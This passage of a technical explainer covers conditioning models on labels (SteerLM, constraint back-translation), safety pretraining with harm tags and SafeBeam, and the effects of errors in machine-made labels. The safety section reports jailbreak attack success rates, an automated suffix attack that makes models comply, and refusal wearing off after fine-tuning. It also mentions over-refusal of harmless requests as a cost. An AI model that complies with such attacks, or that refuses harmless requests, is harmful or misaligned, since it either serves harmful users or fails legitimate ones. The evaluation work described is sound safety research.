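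The SteerLM paper also trained the same model on the same conversations without labels, so any difference between the two must come from the labels. Adding them raised the score on MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades the answers, from 6.29 to 7.54. Reinforcement learning on another public dataset reached 7.21 and took nearly five times as much computing as SteerLM.

Some of the gain may come from longer answers. When generating answers, Wang and colleagues set every desirable attribute to its maximum, including verbosity, and the answers were nearly twice as long as those of the model without labels. Language-model judges often favour longer answers. But Meta's own chat version of Llama 2 wrote even longer answers and scored 6.86, and volunteers in a blind comparison preferred SteerLM's answers 57.5% of the time. SteerLM's score also rose from 0.49 to 0.56 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions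 in which the model chooses between given answers, so length plays no part.

It is harder to tell which labels mattered. Removing any one of the five HelpSteer attributes lowered the MT-Bench score to between 6.92 and 7.17, while removing all five lowered it to 6.90. Either the attributes work only as a set, which seems unlikely, or much of the difference between these scores is due to chance. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, each with one follow-up, and the researchers don't say how much scores vary between training runs.

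Requesting a label worked much better for some attributes than for others. Turning verbosity up raised the average answer length from 422 characters to 1,125, but turning complexity up raised the reading level only from 8.5 to 9.1 school grades. The change in complexity can look larger in individual answers. When asked what gravity is, the model called it "the force that pulls everything towards each other" at low complexity and brought in the curvature of spacetime at high complexity. The reading level formula is based on syllable counts and sentence length, so it may not reflect this kind of change.

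### Adding constraints a response already meets

SteerLM's labels are numbers on a fixed scale, but users ask for what they want in words, such as "in under 500 words, with a heading for each step". Instructions with several such constraints are rare in training data. *Constraint Back-translation Improves Complex Instruction Following of Large Language Models* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2024) addresses this shortage. At the time, strong models often broke one or more of the constraints, so writing new instructions and having a strong model answer them would have produced many wrong pairs.

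Their solution was to work backwards from responses that people had already written. Given an instruction x and a response y, a model describes features of y, such as its length, structure and tone, and adds them to x as a set of constraints c that y already satisfies. The student then trains on the unchanged y, given x and c. This is again conditioning on a label, here one written in plain language.

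Qi and colleagues took 4,500 good instruction-response pairs from four public datasets, all with responses over 300 words. They prompted Llama 3 70B to list constraints that each response met, giving 13 common types as examples. The model then checked its list and removed any constraint that the response failed. For six types, including length, keywords and punctuation, the researchers used short programs instead. To make a length constraint, a program counted the words in the response and filled in a template with a range that included the count. Each finished instruction had about seven constraints, drawn at random from those found for its response. Different draws from the same pairs gave 13,500 examples.

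These labels are easier to check than most. A program can check whether each example meets a constraint such as "between 350 and 450 words", whereas a reviewer judging a harm score of 3 has to interpret a definition, and careful people may disagree. Constraints on tone and style are harder to check because the researchers have only a model's opinion to rely on, and the same Llama model both proposed and checked those constraints. The researchers reviewed 50 examples by hand and found few errors.

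A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on these examples and ordinary conversations scored 54.5 on IFEval, a test of constraints that programs can check. The fairest comparison is with Conifer, a rival dataset for which GPT-4 wrote everything, including the responses. A Mistral model trained on Conifer scored 53.9. On FollowBench, which also tests style and content, the Conifer model scored slightly higher, 44.9 against 43.3, mainly because of style. Llama 3 70B was a much weaker model than GPT-4, so matching Conifer suggests that describing a response is easier than writing one to order. Qi and colleagues also trained their model on the reverse task, producing the constraints from a finished pair, so the new data may not account for all of the result.

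The method can only add constraints that existing responses meet. Since every response here has more than 300 words, no example can ask for an answer in under 100 words. A developer who wants short answers to informal medical questions would first have to find or write some. Some constraints may also be pointless, such as requiring a random keyword from the response, which is easy to check but which few users would think to ask for.

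### Using labels to make a safer model

Maini and colleagues used their harm scores to filter data, to choose what to rewrite, and to condition the model. Developers usually wait until after pretraining to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and this refusal often wears off when someone trains the model further, even on harmless data. Maini and colleagues wanted to know whether changing the pretraining data would make refusal last longer. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, on 600 billion tokens.

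Pages with a score of 0 were left unchanged. For pages with scores from 1 to 3, Llama 3.1 8B rewrote the text as a podcast, textbook chapter, teacher's script, conversation between parent and child, or similar format that explained the subject and why it is sensitive. This produced more than 100 billion tokens. The first prompts made the rewrites so cautious that they left out important details. The researchers got better results when they asked for a script that a teacher could read aloud, with no ideas left out and every sentence safe on its own.

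One example in the paper is a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the rewrite, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains that lynchings were "a very painful part of our history", connected to racism. The paper's excerpt of the rewrite doesn't mention the place, the year, or that such postcards were popular souvenirs. The prompts also aim nearly everything at middle-school children, which narrows the range of styles.

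For each page scored 4 or 5, Llama wrote a dialogue in which one person asks for something harmful and the other politely refuses and explains why. It then turned these dialogues into short educational articles about the moral point, which the researchers call moral education data.

Maini and colleagues counted phrases from a list of harmful ones and found far fewer in the rewrites than in the original pages. This check is crude, because the list includes "suicide hotline", so a page that urges someone to call one is counted as more harmful.

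Conditioning came in through a harm tag, a special token that the researchers inserted at random places in unsafe text, amounting to about 5% of its length. They never put it in safe text. Korbak and colleagues had tried something similar in 2023 with much smaller models and labels for human preferences. A SteerLM user requests a label, whereas here the aim is to avoid one. A search method called SafeBeam does this while the model is writing. It keeps several possible continuations going at once and, for each continuation y′, computes

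p_θ(tag | y′)

which is the probability that the next token would be the harm tag. It throws out the half with the highest values, keeps the most probable of the rest, and repeats this at every token. The tag works as a built-in harm detector, though the model has to do extra work for every word it writes.

To test the models, the researchers used harmful requests from four public benchmarks and measured attack success, the share of requests the model went along with. They tested each model after pretraining (with requests reworded as text to complete), again after instruction tuning that included refusals, and once more after further training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with nothing harmful in it. These are the results from Maini and colleagues:

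| Stage | Ordinary pretraining | Safety pretraining | Safety pretraining with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| After instruction tuning | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| After mathematics training | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

The main result is the fall in attack success from 38.8% to 8.4% in the last row (Maini and colleagues give 8.4% in their abstract and 8.3% in their chart). All three models looked safe after instruction tuning, and the differences between them appeared only after the mathematics training. Maini and colleagues describe the safety-pretrained models as "highly robust" to mathematics training, but it still weakened refusal, and without SafeBeam, attack success rose from 0.7% to 23.0%.

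### How much came from rewriting and how much from tags

Adding the changes one at a time shows what each contributed. All the figures are for attack success after the mathematics training:

| Pretraining data | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Unchanged web data | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| With refusals added | 25.1% |
| With moral education data added | 23.0% |
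| With harm tags and SafeBeam | 8.3% |

Filtering alone made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues think a model never trained on harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The difference is only 5 points and might be chance, but they saw the same effect in later experiments.

Adding the rewritten pages then lowered the attack success rate by 10.2 points, and adding the refusals lowered it by another 8.5. The researchers credit moral education with the largest gain, but their chart shows a drop of only 2.1 points, to 23.0%. Their text gives the final rate as 20.0%, which would make the drop 5.1 points, still less than for rewriting or refusals.

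Adding tags and SafeBeam gives the largest single improvement, 14.7 points. That is about half of the headline improvement, and the changes to the text account for the rest. A developer who can't use SafeBeam, perhaps because it makes the model too slow, should expect a result closer to 23% than to 8%.

To test whether tags must be added during pretraining, the researchers also took an ordinary pretrained model and added tags only during instruction tuning. Attacks succeeded about 30% of the time, compared with about 8% for the model that had tags in pretraining. The researchers conclude that adding tags late is much less effective. But the model with tags in pretraining also seems to have been trained on the rewritten pages, refusals and moral education data, which the other model lacked. Some of the 22-point difference must come from that extra data, so the comparison exaggerates how much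 the timing of the tags matters.

### What it costs

General ability barely changed. The average over nine standard benchmarks was 42.8% with unchanged data, 43.5% with the rewritten pages, and 42.9% when refusals and moral education were added to the rewritten pages. Scores on the mathematics problems fell from 7.0% to 4.7%, but a model this small can hardly do them.

A safer model may also refuse harmless requests that sound harmful. Maini and colleagues mention "modest impacts on helpfulness via over-refusal" in their introduction but report no such effect in their results section. On 300 harmless requests about touchy subjects, the safety-pretrained model was more helpful than the ordinary one. However, that test appears to have used ordinary decoding, whereas the 8.4% figure depends on SafeBeam. We expect more refusals with SafeBeam, because it steers away from anything the model associates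 with the harm tag, and the tags came from classifiers that flag too much.

The follow-up paper, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), supports this with tests on everyday requests from the Alpaca dataset. With ordinary decoding, models that had the safety data from early on refused slightly less often than models that got it later or never. With SafeBeam, they refused slightly more often, though a larger share of the answers they gave were helpful. SafeBeam can also end an answer abruptly when the model produces the harm tag itself, and the developer then has to substitute a standard refusal.

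### When to start

The follow-up mainly tested whether to include the safety data from the start of training. Sam and colleagues trained three models of the same kind as before, adding the rewritten pages, refusals and tags either from the start or after 20% or 60% of the 600 billion tokens. The two models that received this data later trained on only safe pages until then, and a fourth model trained on only safe pages throughout.

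The best time to introduce the safety data depended on how the model was used. With ordinary decoding, the safest models at the end of pretraining were those that got the safety data 20% or 60% of the way through, and the model with only safe pages was the least safe. After the mathematics training, starting at 20% was best. With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning was best, probably because the model then had longer to learn what the harm tag goes with. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activations also told safe from unsafe text most easily when the tags were there from the start.

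SafeBeam did better with a later start in one test, which used an automated attack that searches for a string of characters to add to a harmful request so that the model complies. Models that started at 20% or 60% resisted it much better than those that started at 0% or never. With ordinary decoding, the timing made no clear difference. A developer who is mainly worried about deliberate attacks might therefore choose a different schedule from one who is worried about customers retraining the model.

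The safety data didn't reduce general ability here either. The average over seven benchmarks was 37.2% with the safety data from the start and 36.1% without it. The difference was larger on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, where the scores were 12.7% with the data and 6.0% without it. This might mean that the rewritten pages preserve facts that filtering removes, but the evidence is weak, because in the first paper a model with only safe pages did slightly better on TriviaQA than one with all the safety data.

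Starting earlier also increases the total amount of safety data, so the experiment doesn't separate timing from quantity. Sam and colleagues point out that more wasn't always safer, so quantity can't be the whole explanation. To separate the two, researchers would have to give every model the same amount of safety data on different schedules. The error bars for attack success reflect variation from repeatedly sampling answers, but not from pretraining the models again.

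Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, argue that a model pretrained only on safe data can still combine pieces of harmless knowledge into something harmful. A classifier that scores one page at a time can't catch this, however accurate it is. Their alternative is to insert short reflections about safety at regular points in the pretraining text, so that the model learns to monitor what it is writing.

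## Errors in machine-made labels and what they do to the trained model

A teacher model that labels 20,000 question-answer pairs will get some of them wrong. The harm depends on how many labels are wrong and on whether the errors are random or systematic. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) attributes random errors to ambiguous texts or chance in sampling a model's output, and systematic errors to models that always misclassify certain topics or do worse on some styles of writing.

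A student model with enough examples can average out random errors, such as the hypothetical developer's teacher occasionally labelling a casual question as formal. But if the teacher labels every terse message from a doctor as a patient's question, the error is systematic, and the student learns it as if it were correct.

### Random errors

Suppose that each label is +1 for an informal question or −1 for a formal one, and that the teacher flips each label with probability r, whatever the text. Take all the questions with some feature, such as no punctuation, and let m be the average of their true labels. If m is above zero, the feature is a sign of informality. Each true label stays the same with probability 1 − r and changes sign with probability r, so the average of the noisy labels is

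(1 − r)m + r(−m) = (1 − 2r)m

Flipping a fraction r of the labels multiplies the signal by 1 − 2r. With r = 0.2, a feature whose true average is 0.5 appears to average 0.3. The sign stays the same as long as r is below 0.5, so a student with enough data still learns that the feature indicates informality.

It needs more data because the weaker signal is harder to tell from chance. If a feature is only a weak sign, the average of n labels varies by about 1/√n, with or without the flips. The ratio of signal to chance variation is therefore about (1 − 2r)m√n, and to keep it as high as with clean labels, the developer has to multiply n by

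1 / (1 − 2r)²

This is about 1.6 for r = 0.1, 2.8 for r = 0.2 and 25 for r = 0.4.

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, measured the cost in practice. They trained Laya, a small model that picks one of several options, such as which department should handle a customer's message. A Qwen model had written and labelled the 2,818 training examples. Khan and Misri changed some of the labels and tested Laya on 1,065 examples whose labels they left alone:

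| Labels changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 86.9% |
| 10%, at random | 86.7% |
| 20%, at random | 83.5% |
| 40%, at random | 78.1% |
| 20%, to an easily confused option | 79.4% |

With 20% random errors, each example was worth between 0.34 and 0.39 of a clean one. The formula gives (1 − 2 × 0.2)² = 0.36, but the close match is partly luck, because the formula is for two options and most of Laya's questions had at least three. Extra options make random errors less harmful because the wrong labels scatter. With twelve options and 40% errors, the right option still gets 60% of the labels, and each wrong one gets less than 4%. At 40% errors, each example is worth 0.04 of a clean one according to the formula, but about 0.16 based on Khan and Misri's results.

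*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) trained GPT-2, a small Qwen model and Llama 2 7B on sentiment, question answering and translation, with 20%, 30% or 40% of the answers wrong. Wrong answers did much more damage than spelling or grammar mistakes in the inputs, which hardly mattered. But the damage didn't grow steadily with the error rate. Llama 2's accuracy on sentiment was 94.1% with clean labels, 91.6% with 20% wrong, 95.1% with 30% and 85.1% with 40%. Its F1 score on question answering was 85.7 with clean labels, 79.0 with 20% wrong, 52.2 with 30% and 73.9 with 40%. The paper trained each model only once at each noise level, and single runs can be very misleading.

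These variations are probably due to chance. When the researchers repeated the sentiment training at 40% with three other random seeds, which set details such as the order of the examples, accuracy was 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. The formula describes the average result, and with this many errors a single run can be far from it.

The harm also depended on which labels were wrong. With 40% of the labels flipped, GPT-2 scored 82.3% on sentiment when the researchers chose the examples at random, but 75.5% when they chose the examples with the most influence on the model. The main results give the 75.5% figure, so they seem to overstate the harm from random errors, at least for GPT-2.

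### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows how often the teacher makes each kind of mistake can allow for it in training. The error rates go into a noise transition matrix T, in which T_ij is the probability that the teacher writes label j when the true label is i. Suppose that the hypothetical developer's teacher recognises 95% of the informal medical questions (its sensitivity) and correctly rejects 98% of everything else (its specificity). The matrix is then:

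| True kind | Labelled informal medical | Labelled other |
|---|---|---|
| Informal medical | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Other | 0.02 | 0.98 |

Patrini and colleagues proposed a way to use this matrix, called forward loss correction, in 2017. The student gives a probability p_i to each possible true label i. The training program converts these into the probability that the teacher would write label j,

p̃_j = Σ_i p_i T_ij

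and uses −log p̃_j as the loss, where j is the label the teacher actually wrote. For example, suppose that the teacher flips a fifth of all labels, and the student is 99% sure that a question is formal but the label is "informal". The ordinary loss is −log 0.01, or 4.6. The corrected probability is 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.206, which gives a loss of only 1.6. The label is probably wrong, and it now pulls on the student much less.

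To fill in the matrix, the developer needs gold labels or a good guess. The method also assumes that the error rate depends only on the true label, but some texts are harder to label than others. *Where LLM Annotators Fail* (2026), which classifies items in a network, estimates a separate matrix for each cluster of similar items. With labels from GPT-5.4-mini, this beat a rival method in eight of ten comparisons, although only four of the margins were larger than the rival's variation between runs. If several people or models have labelled the data, the developer can instead estimate how reliable each one is. *REALM* (2026) gives each annotator a probability of being right, whereas ordinary fine-tuning treats them all as equally reliable.

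### Errors that follow a pattern

Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, use KL divergence to split a student's error into two parts. Let P be the true distribution of labels given the text, P_S the teacher's distribution (Q in the earlier notation), and P̂ the distribution the student learns. Averaged over possible training sets, the error is approximately

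KL(P ‖ P_S) + KL(P_S ‖ P̂)

KL(P ‖ P_S) measures how far the teacher is from the truth, and KL(P_S ‖ P̂) measures how far the student is from the teacher. More machine labels bring the student closer to the teacher, but even an unlimited number would not change KL(P ‖ P_S).

Random flips also make some of the teacher's labels wrong, but they mostly affect the student's confidence. If the teacher flips 20% of the labels, a student that copies it perfectly is 80% sure of answers that deserve 100%, but still picks the right label. Khan and Misri saw this loss of confidence in Laya, whose average confidence was 6.6 points above its accuracy with clean labels and 12.3 points below it with 20% random errors. Some of the change may have come from the trainer, which used mislabelled examples to adjust the model's confidence. Systematic errors do more harm. If the teacher mislabels most messages from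 doctors, a student that copies it gets most of them wrong too, and more labels from the same teacher make it more confident in those errors instead of correcting them.

Systematic errors do more harm than random ones, even when most labels are still right. For the last row of Laya's results, Khan and Misri changed 20% of the labels to the option that Laya most easily confused with the right one, so many login questions were labelled as password questions. Laya's score fell by 7.4 points, compared with 3.4 for random errors at the same rate. The experiment doesn't show whether the wrong labels did more harm because they were consistent with each other or because they were plausible.

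Real errors seem to fall between random mistakes and mix-ups of easily confused options. A model from another family disagreed with 3.5% of the test labels. In 16 of the 33 disagreements about which option to choose (48%), it picked the easily confused one, compared with the 27% expected by chance. Khan and Misri estimate that a 3.5% error rate would lower Laya's score by 0.1 points if the errors were random and by 1.3 points if they were all mix-ups of easily confused options.

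*LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026) tests whether a larger number of machine labels can make up for their lower quality. Four small language models trained on 1,497 human labels scored 2.9 to 3.3 F1 points higher than the same models trained on 1,497 machine labels. With 11,451 machine labels, the gap narrowed to between 1.1 and 2.3 points. This fits the formula, though two dataset sizes are too few to tell whether the gap would eventually close. The machine labels cost less than 70 US cents, including the tests to choose a labeller, so many developers would accept the lower scores.

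### When the attribute is rare

If a teacher with 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity labels the 20,000 pairs, only about 26% of those it flags as informal medical questions will be correct. It will flag 95% of the 150 real ones, or about 142, but also 2% of the other 19,850 pairs, or 397, for a total of about 540.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because this teacher labels 98% of the pairs correctly, while one that never flagged anything would score 99.25%. The false alarms outnumber the correct flags because other pairs outnumber informal medical ones by 132 to 1. For 90% of the flagged pairs to be right at the same sensitivity, the specificity would have to be 99.92%.

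If the developer uses the labels to measure the coverage gap, informal medical questions appear to make up 2.7% of the data (540 pairs) instead of 0.75%. To reach the target of 1,000, the developer would add 460 pairs instead of 850 and end up with only 610 real ones. If the developer shows the flagged pairs more often in training, about three quarters of the repeated pairs would be the wrong kind of question. If the developer uses the labels as conditioning tags, most pairs tagged as informal medical questions would be something else.

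It is easier to correct the count than the labels. Statisticians call sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 Youden's J. Here J is 0.93, and if both error rates equal r, J is 1 − 2r, the same factor by which random flips shrink the signal. The true share of the attribute is

(flagged share − false alarm rate) / J = (0.027 − 0.02) / 0.93 ≈ 0.0075

which gives back the 150 questions. But this works only if the developer knows the false alarm rate very precisely. An estimate of 1.5% instead of 2% would give 256 questions, and 2.5% would give 43.

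A corrected count also doesn't show which of the 540 flags are right. Zhang and Martinez (2025) report a similar result in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, where they used language models to judge whether answers were correct. For models with a small J, a set of human labels improved the estimate of how many answers were correct but didn't help classify individual answers.

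### What happened to small classifiers

Lu and Smith tested machine labels on four datasets: film reviews, product descriptions, political manifestos and tweets that may be hateful or offensive. Two Qwen models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, labelled the training texts using three examples in the prompt. Lu and Smith then trained RoBERTa, a small language model often used for classification, five times on each set of labels. The table gives average scores on test sets with gold labels.

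| Dataset and measure | Gold labels | 3B labeller | 7B labeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, accuracy | 93.8% | 93.3% | 93.0% |
| Products, accuracy | 96.3% | 66.1% | 92.7% |
| Manifestos, accuracy | 83.6% | 66.0% | 71.5% |
| Manifestos, F1 | 79.4 | 41.9 | 60.6 |
| Tweets, accuracy | 91.1% | 86.9% | 83.9% |
| Tweets, F1 | 75.2 | 65.2 | 56.5 |

Machine labels did almost no harm on film reviews, where the label records only whether the reviewer liked the film. On products, the larger labeller recovered most of the loss, but on tweets it did worse than the smaller one. The F1 score, which here gives each class equal weight, fell further than accuracy on the manifestos and tweets, where some classes are much rarer than others. Lu and Smith read the errors and found that both the labeller and the classifier did worst on the rare classes.

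Classifiers trained on machine labels were also less consistent. With gold labels, all five training runs gave the same answer on 82% of the manifesto texts. Agreement fell to 50% with the 3-billion-parameter labeller and to 30% with the larger one. Average accuracy wouldn't show this inconsistency, which matters to someone whose post gets through one version of a filter but not the next. Scores also levelled off sooner with machine labels as the training set grew, as expected if the remaining error comes from the labeller.

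Lu and Smith tried two remedies that replace doubtful machine labels with gold ones. The first replaces the labels the labeller was least certain about. It didn't raise accuracy on products (91.8%, against 92.7% without it) and lowered it on tweets. This may be because a model is often confident in its systematic errors, so replacing its least certain labels misses them. The second has the labeller classify each text several times with different examples in the prompt, and uses a gold label whenever the answer changes. That raised accuracy to 95.1% on products, 81.6% on manifestos and 89.2% on tweets. Some of this gain comes from having more gold labels, but Lu and Smith didn't measure how much, which would have required replacing the same number of labels at random.

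### How machine errors differ from random flips

*Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3 70B's labelling errors with random flips on a set of sentences labelled by how two things in each are related. About half the labels were wrong in both cases. Random flips gave every class about the same error rate and spread the wrong labels evenly over the other classes, whereas Llama made far more errors on some classes than on others and tended to choose related classes when it was wrong. Two other language models confused the classes in similar ways. A single error rate r therefore describes machine labels poorly, and asking another model may produce the same mistake.

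One remedy first picks out examples that seem mislabelled because they stayed far from others with the same label during training. For each one, it takes the labels of the most similar trusted examples as candidates, and another model learns to choose among them. This raised classifiers' scores by about 7% on average.

Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026), in *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, studied labels for names, such as those of people, places or diseases. A labeller can miss a name, invent one, or give a real one the wrong type or boundaries. The mix of errors depended on the prompt as well as the model. On one set of news articles, invented names made up 16% of gpt-oss-120b's errors with a prompt that specified the output format in detail, and 43% with a basic prompt.

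Student models trained on a language model's labels performed about as well as the language model itself. On four datasets, their F1 scores were within about 3 points of the language model's, but 9 to 17 points below those of students trained on clean labels. On one dataset, the language model scored 66.2, its student 65.5, and a student trained on clean labels 82.0.

Merdjanovska and colleagues tried leaving words out of the loss when the student disagreed with the label and its confidence suggested the label was wrong. This worked only when they handled each type of error separately. On medical abstracts, leaving out every suspicious label lowered the average F1 score from 69.6 to 64.4, while leaving out only words suspected of being missed names raised it to 70.7. On a set of Wikipedia articles where 64% of the errors were invented names, leaving out suspected invented names raised the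 score from 60.2 to 64.8. On average, the best method for each dataset gained only 0.8 to 2.0 points with the smaller student, so most of the gap to clean labels remained.

The developer's instructions can also cause systematic errors. In *MultiSoc-4D* (Pramanik, Antu and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok labelled over 58,000 Bengali social media comments. The prompt told them to answer "No" whenever they were unsure if a comment was hateful or sarcastic. The models labelled 1.85% of comments as hateful, compared with 9.2% in a reference set that people had checked. Pramanik and colleagues conclude that the models missed 79% of the hateful comments. They seem to have calculated this from the two percentages, so the true figure could be higher if some of the comments labelled hateful were not. An "unsure" label would have let people check the doubtful comments.

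The direction of labelling errors can depend on the model. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes research in which Flan-T5 and a similar model reported too little abuse, while Llama 2 Chat and GPT-3.5 reported too much. Each model erred in the same direction across datasets and prompts. These are old models, but Maini and colleagues found that newer Llama models also gave high harm scores to harmless web pages. A developer who switches labelling models partway through a dataset could therefore create a jump in the labels that doesn't reflect any change in the texts.

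### Labels from stronger models

Many of these experiments used small or old models as labellers, and newer ones can be much better. *From Tool to Teammate* (2026) describes using coding agents to refine a prompt for labelling educational dialogues. With the refined prompt, labels from GPT-5.2 reached a kappa of 0.93, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect. But the study evaluated only the labels and did not train a student model on them.

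Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, did train students. The task is to choose the dictionary sense of a word in context, such as whether "bank" means a riverside or a financial institution. They had GPT-5.5 relabel SemCor, a standard training set with 226,036 human-labelled words. It disagreed with 21.3% of the human labels. They then retrained three existing classifiers on the new labels, changing nothing else, and tested them on human-labelled data that the relabelling hadn't touched:

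| Classifier | Original labels | Labels from GPT-5.5 | Labels from Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEM | 77.7% | 81.1% | 79.8% |
| ESCHER | 79.6% | 82.4% | 81.6% |
| ConSeC | 81.6% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

With the new labels, the classifiers agreed more with human annotators, which suggests that the labels did not mainly reflect GPT-5.5's habits. Scores rose by 11.7 to 17.6 points on words used in a less common sense and fell by 0.5 to 3.3 points on words used in their most common sense. The human annotators seem to have chosen the most common sense too often, and the classifiers had learned this error from them.

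Relabelling moved the training labels closer to the truth here and helped the rare senses most, whereas in Lu and Smith's experiments it moved them further away and did the most harm to rare classes. KL(P ‖ P_S) can therefore be smaller for a strong model than for the people who made the original labels. Relabelling can also be inexpensive. The labels cost $866 with GPT-5.5 and $155 with Gemma 4 31B, an open model.

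This is strong evidence for word senses, where the model chooses from a list of dictionary definitions. It doesn't show that GPT-5.5 would do as well with a developer's own definition of "informal" or "harmful". Even with a dictionary, some labels have no clear right answer. On the words that Philippov and colleagues found hardest, three professional dictionary editors agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.54.

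### Auditing the labels

An audit starts with a gold sample that people label without seeing the machine's answers. Like the pilot, the sample needs more rare examples than a random draw would give, so it should be stratified, with a set number of examples drawn from each of several groups. The hypothetical developer could draw 200 of the 540 flagged pairs, 200 unflagged medical pairs and 200 of the rest. To estimate the overall error rate, the developer has to weight each group's error rate by the group's size in the full dataset.

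Checking 200 flagged pairs would show that only about a quarter are flagged correctly. The developer could then have people read all 540 flagged pairs and remove the false alarms. Finding what the teacher missed is much harder, because only seven or eight informal medical questions are among the 19,460 unflagged pairs. A random sample of 400 unflagged pairs would contain 0.15 such questions on average. Searching for likely examples, as in the pilot, improves the chance of finding them, but a stratified sample can still miss mistakes on a kind of question that nobody thought to treat as a separate group.

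With gold labels, the developer can draw up a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often each true label received each machine label. Dividing each count by the total for its true label estimates the noise transition matrix. Each group should have its own matrix, because a specificity of 98% overall could hide one of 80% on short messages from doctors. But error rates for small groups are unreliable. With 20 examples, one more mistake changes the rate by 5 percentage points. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026) recommends reading the errors by hand and checking whether they are related to the wording of the prompt, the length of the input or the type of concept. Systematic errors are the most useful to find, since one change to the prompt may fix many of them.

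Some apparent errors come from the labelling scheme and not the model. To estimate how many, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, give the model's instructions to two people who didn't help make the gold labels. For labels on a scale, such as harm from 0 to 5, they separate scores that are off by one from those that are off by more. If the new annotators are off by one on a share h of examples, and the model on a share m, they attribute

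m × h / (h + m)

to the ambiguity of the task and the rest to the model. With h = 10% and m = 15%, that makes 6% ambiguity and 9% model error. The formula is only a rough guide. If people and the model are off equally often, it blames the model for half of its errors, even though the task might explain them all. The test also can't detect a mistake that the new annotators share with whoever made the gold labels.

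Repeated labelling, in which the same model labels each example several times, reveals labels that change by chance. It does little to reveal systematic errors, because the model tends to repeat them. Zhang and Martinez collected ten judgments per item from each of seven open models. If ρ is the correlation between two judgments of the same item, then N judgments carry as much information as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

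independent ones. On the half-correct, half-incorrect set, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgments were worth only 1.07 to 1.81. A standard statistical method for estimating error rates from repeated labels, which assumes that they are independent, underestimated the total error in all 42 of their tests.

Labels from a different model are more informative, and people can review the examples on which the two models disagree, though there may be many. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), three strong models sorted 32,768 texts into categories, and any two of them agreed on only 72% to 75% of the texts. At that rate, the hypothetical developer would have at least 5,000 disagreements to review. A more precise labelling scheme should reduce that number.

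Reviewing only disagreements misses the errors that both models make. In Pramanik and colleagues' Bengali data, agreement looked high because the models nearly all answered "No", but when the researchers corrected for this, agreement on sarcasm was no better than chance. People should therefore also check some examples on which the models agree, especially for rare attributes.

A small classifier trained on the labels needs its own check. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to label passages from scientific papers, then trained a small classifier on the results. As the paper points out, testing the classifier on more of those labels measures only agreement with DeepSeek, the same limit as in the Trillion report. To find out how often the classifier is right, the developer has to keep some gold examples out of training and test it on those, group by group. This test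 can't reveal errors in the gold labels themselves. An audit of GPT-5.5 against SemCor's human labels would have counted 21.3% of its answers as wrong, though training on those answers made the classifiers better.

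## Rewriting text and instructions to cover what is missing

To get 850 more informal medical questions, the hypothetical developer could have a teacher model reword the exam-style ones without changing the medical content. But rewording a question often changes what counts as a good answer to it.

### What each kind of rewrite keeps

A rewrite replaces an input x with a new input x′, and the developer has to decide whether the old output y still fits. That depends on what the rewrite holds fixed:

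| Kind of rewrite | What stays fixed | The old label or answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The meaning | Still fits |
| Change of format | The facts | Usually needs a new form |
| Change of one attribute | Everything else | A label often still fits, but a full answer may not |
| Counterfactual edit | Everything except the words that decide the label | Flips |
| Harder or more constrained instruction | The topic and the basic task | Usually needs replacing |

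The prompts that Niklaus and colleagues tested include two that NVIDIA wrote for paraphrasing. One is an instruction to restate the same content in the style of Wikipedia. The other is an instruction to condense the text while keeping technical terms, examples and important values, without adding new claims. Rewrites that change the format follow the source less closely, because a table has room for only some of a page's facts, and a list of frequently asked questions needs questions that may not be on the page.

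A counterfactual edit changes as little of a text as possible while making the old label wrong. If a classifier sorts patients' messages by urgency, "rash, fades when I press a glass on it" and "rash, doesn't fade when I press a glass on it" need different labels, because a rash that doesn't fade can be a sign of meningitis. A classifier trained on both has to learn from the words about fading, since the rest of the message is the same.

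Making an instruction harder can also make the old answer wrong. "What helps with heartburn?" might become "What helps with heartburn if I'm pregnant and taking iron tablets?" An answer that recommends any antacid would now be poor, because antacids can interfere with the iron. Evol-Instruct and similar methods therefore have the teacher write a new response. Qi and colleagues kept the old responses valid by adding only constraints that they already met.

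### A prompt for informal medical questions

Suppose that one of the developer's exam questions reads:

> A 34-year-old woman has had a headache for three days that is worse when supine. She takes a combined oral contraceptive. Fundoscopy shows bilateral papilloedema. What is the most appropriate next investigation?

The answer is MR venography, a scan of the veins that drain the brain, because she may have a blood clot in one of them. The developer could use this prompt:

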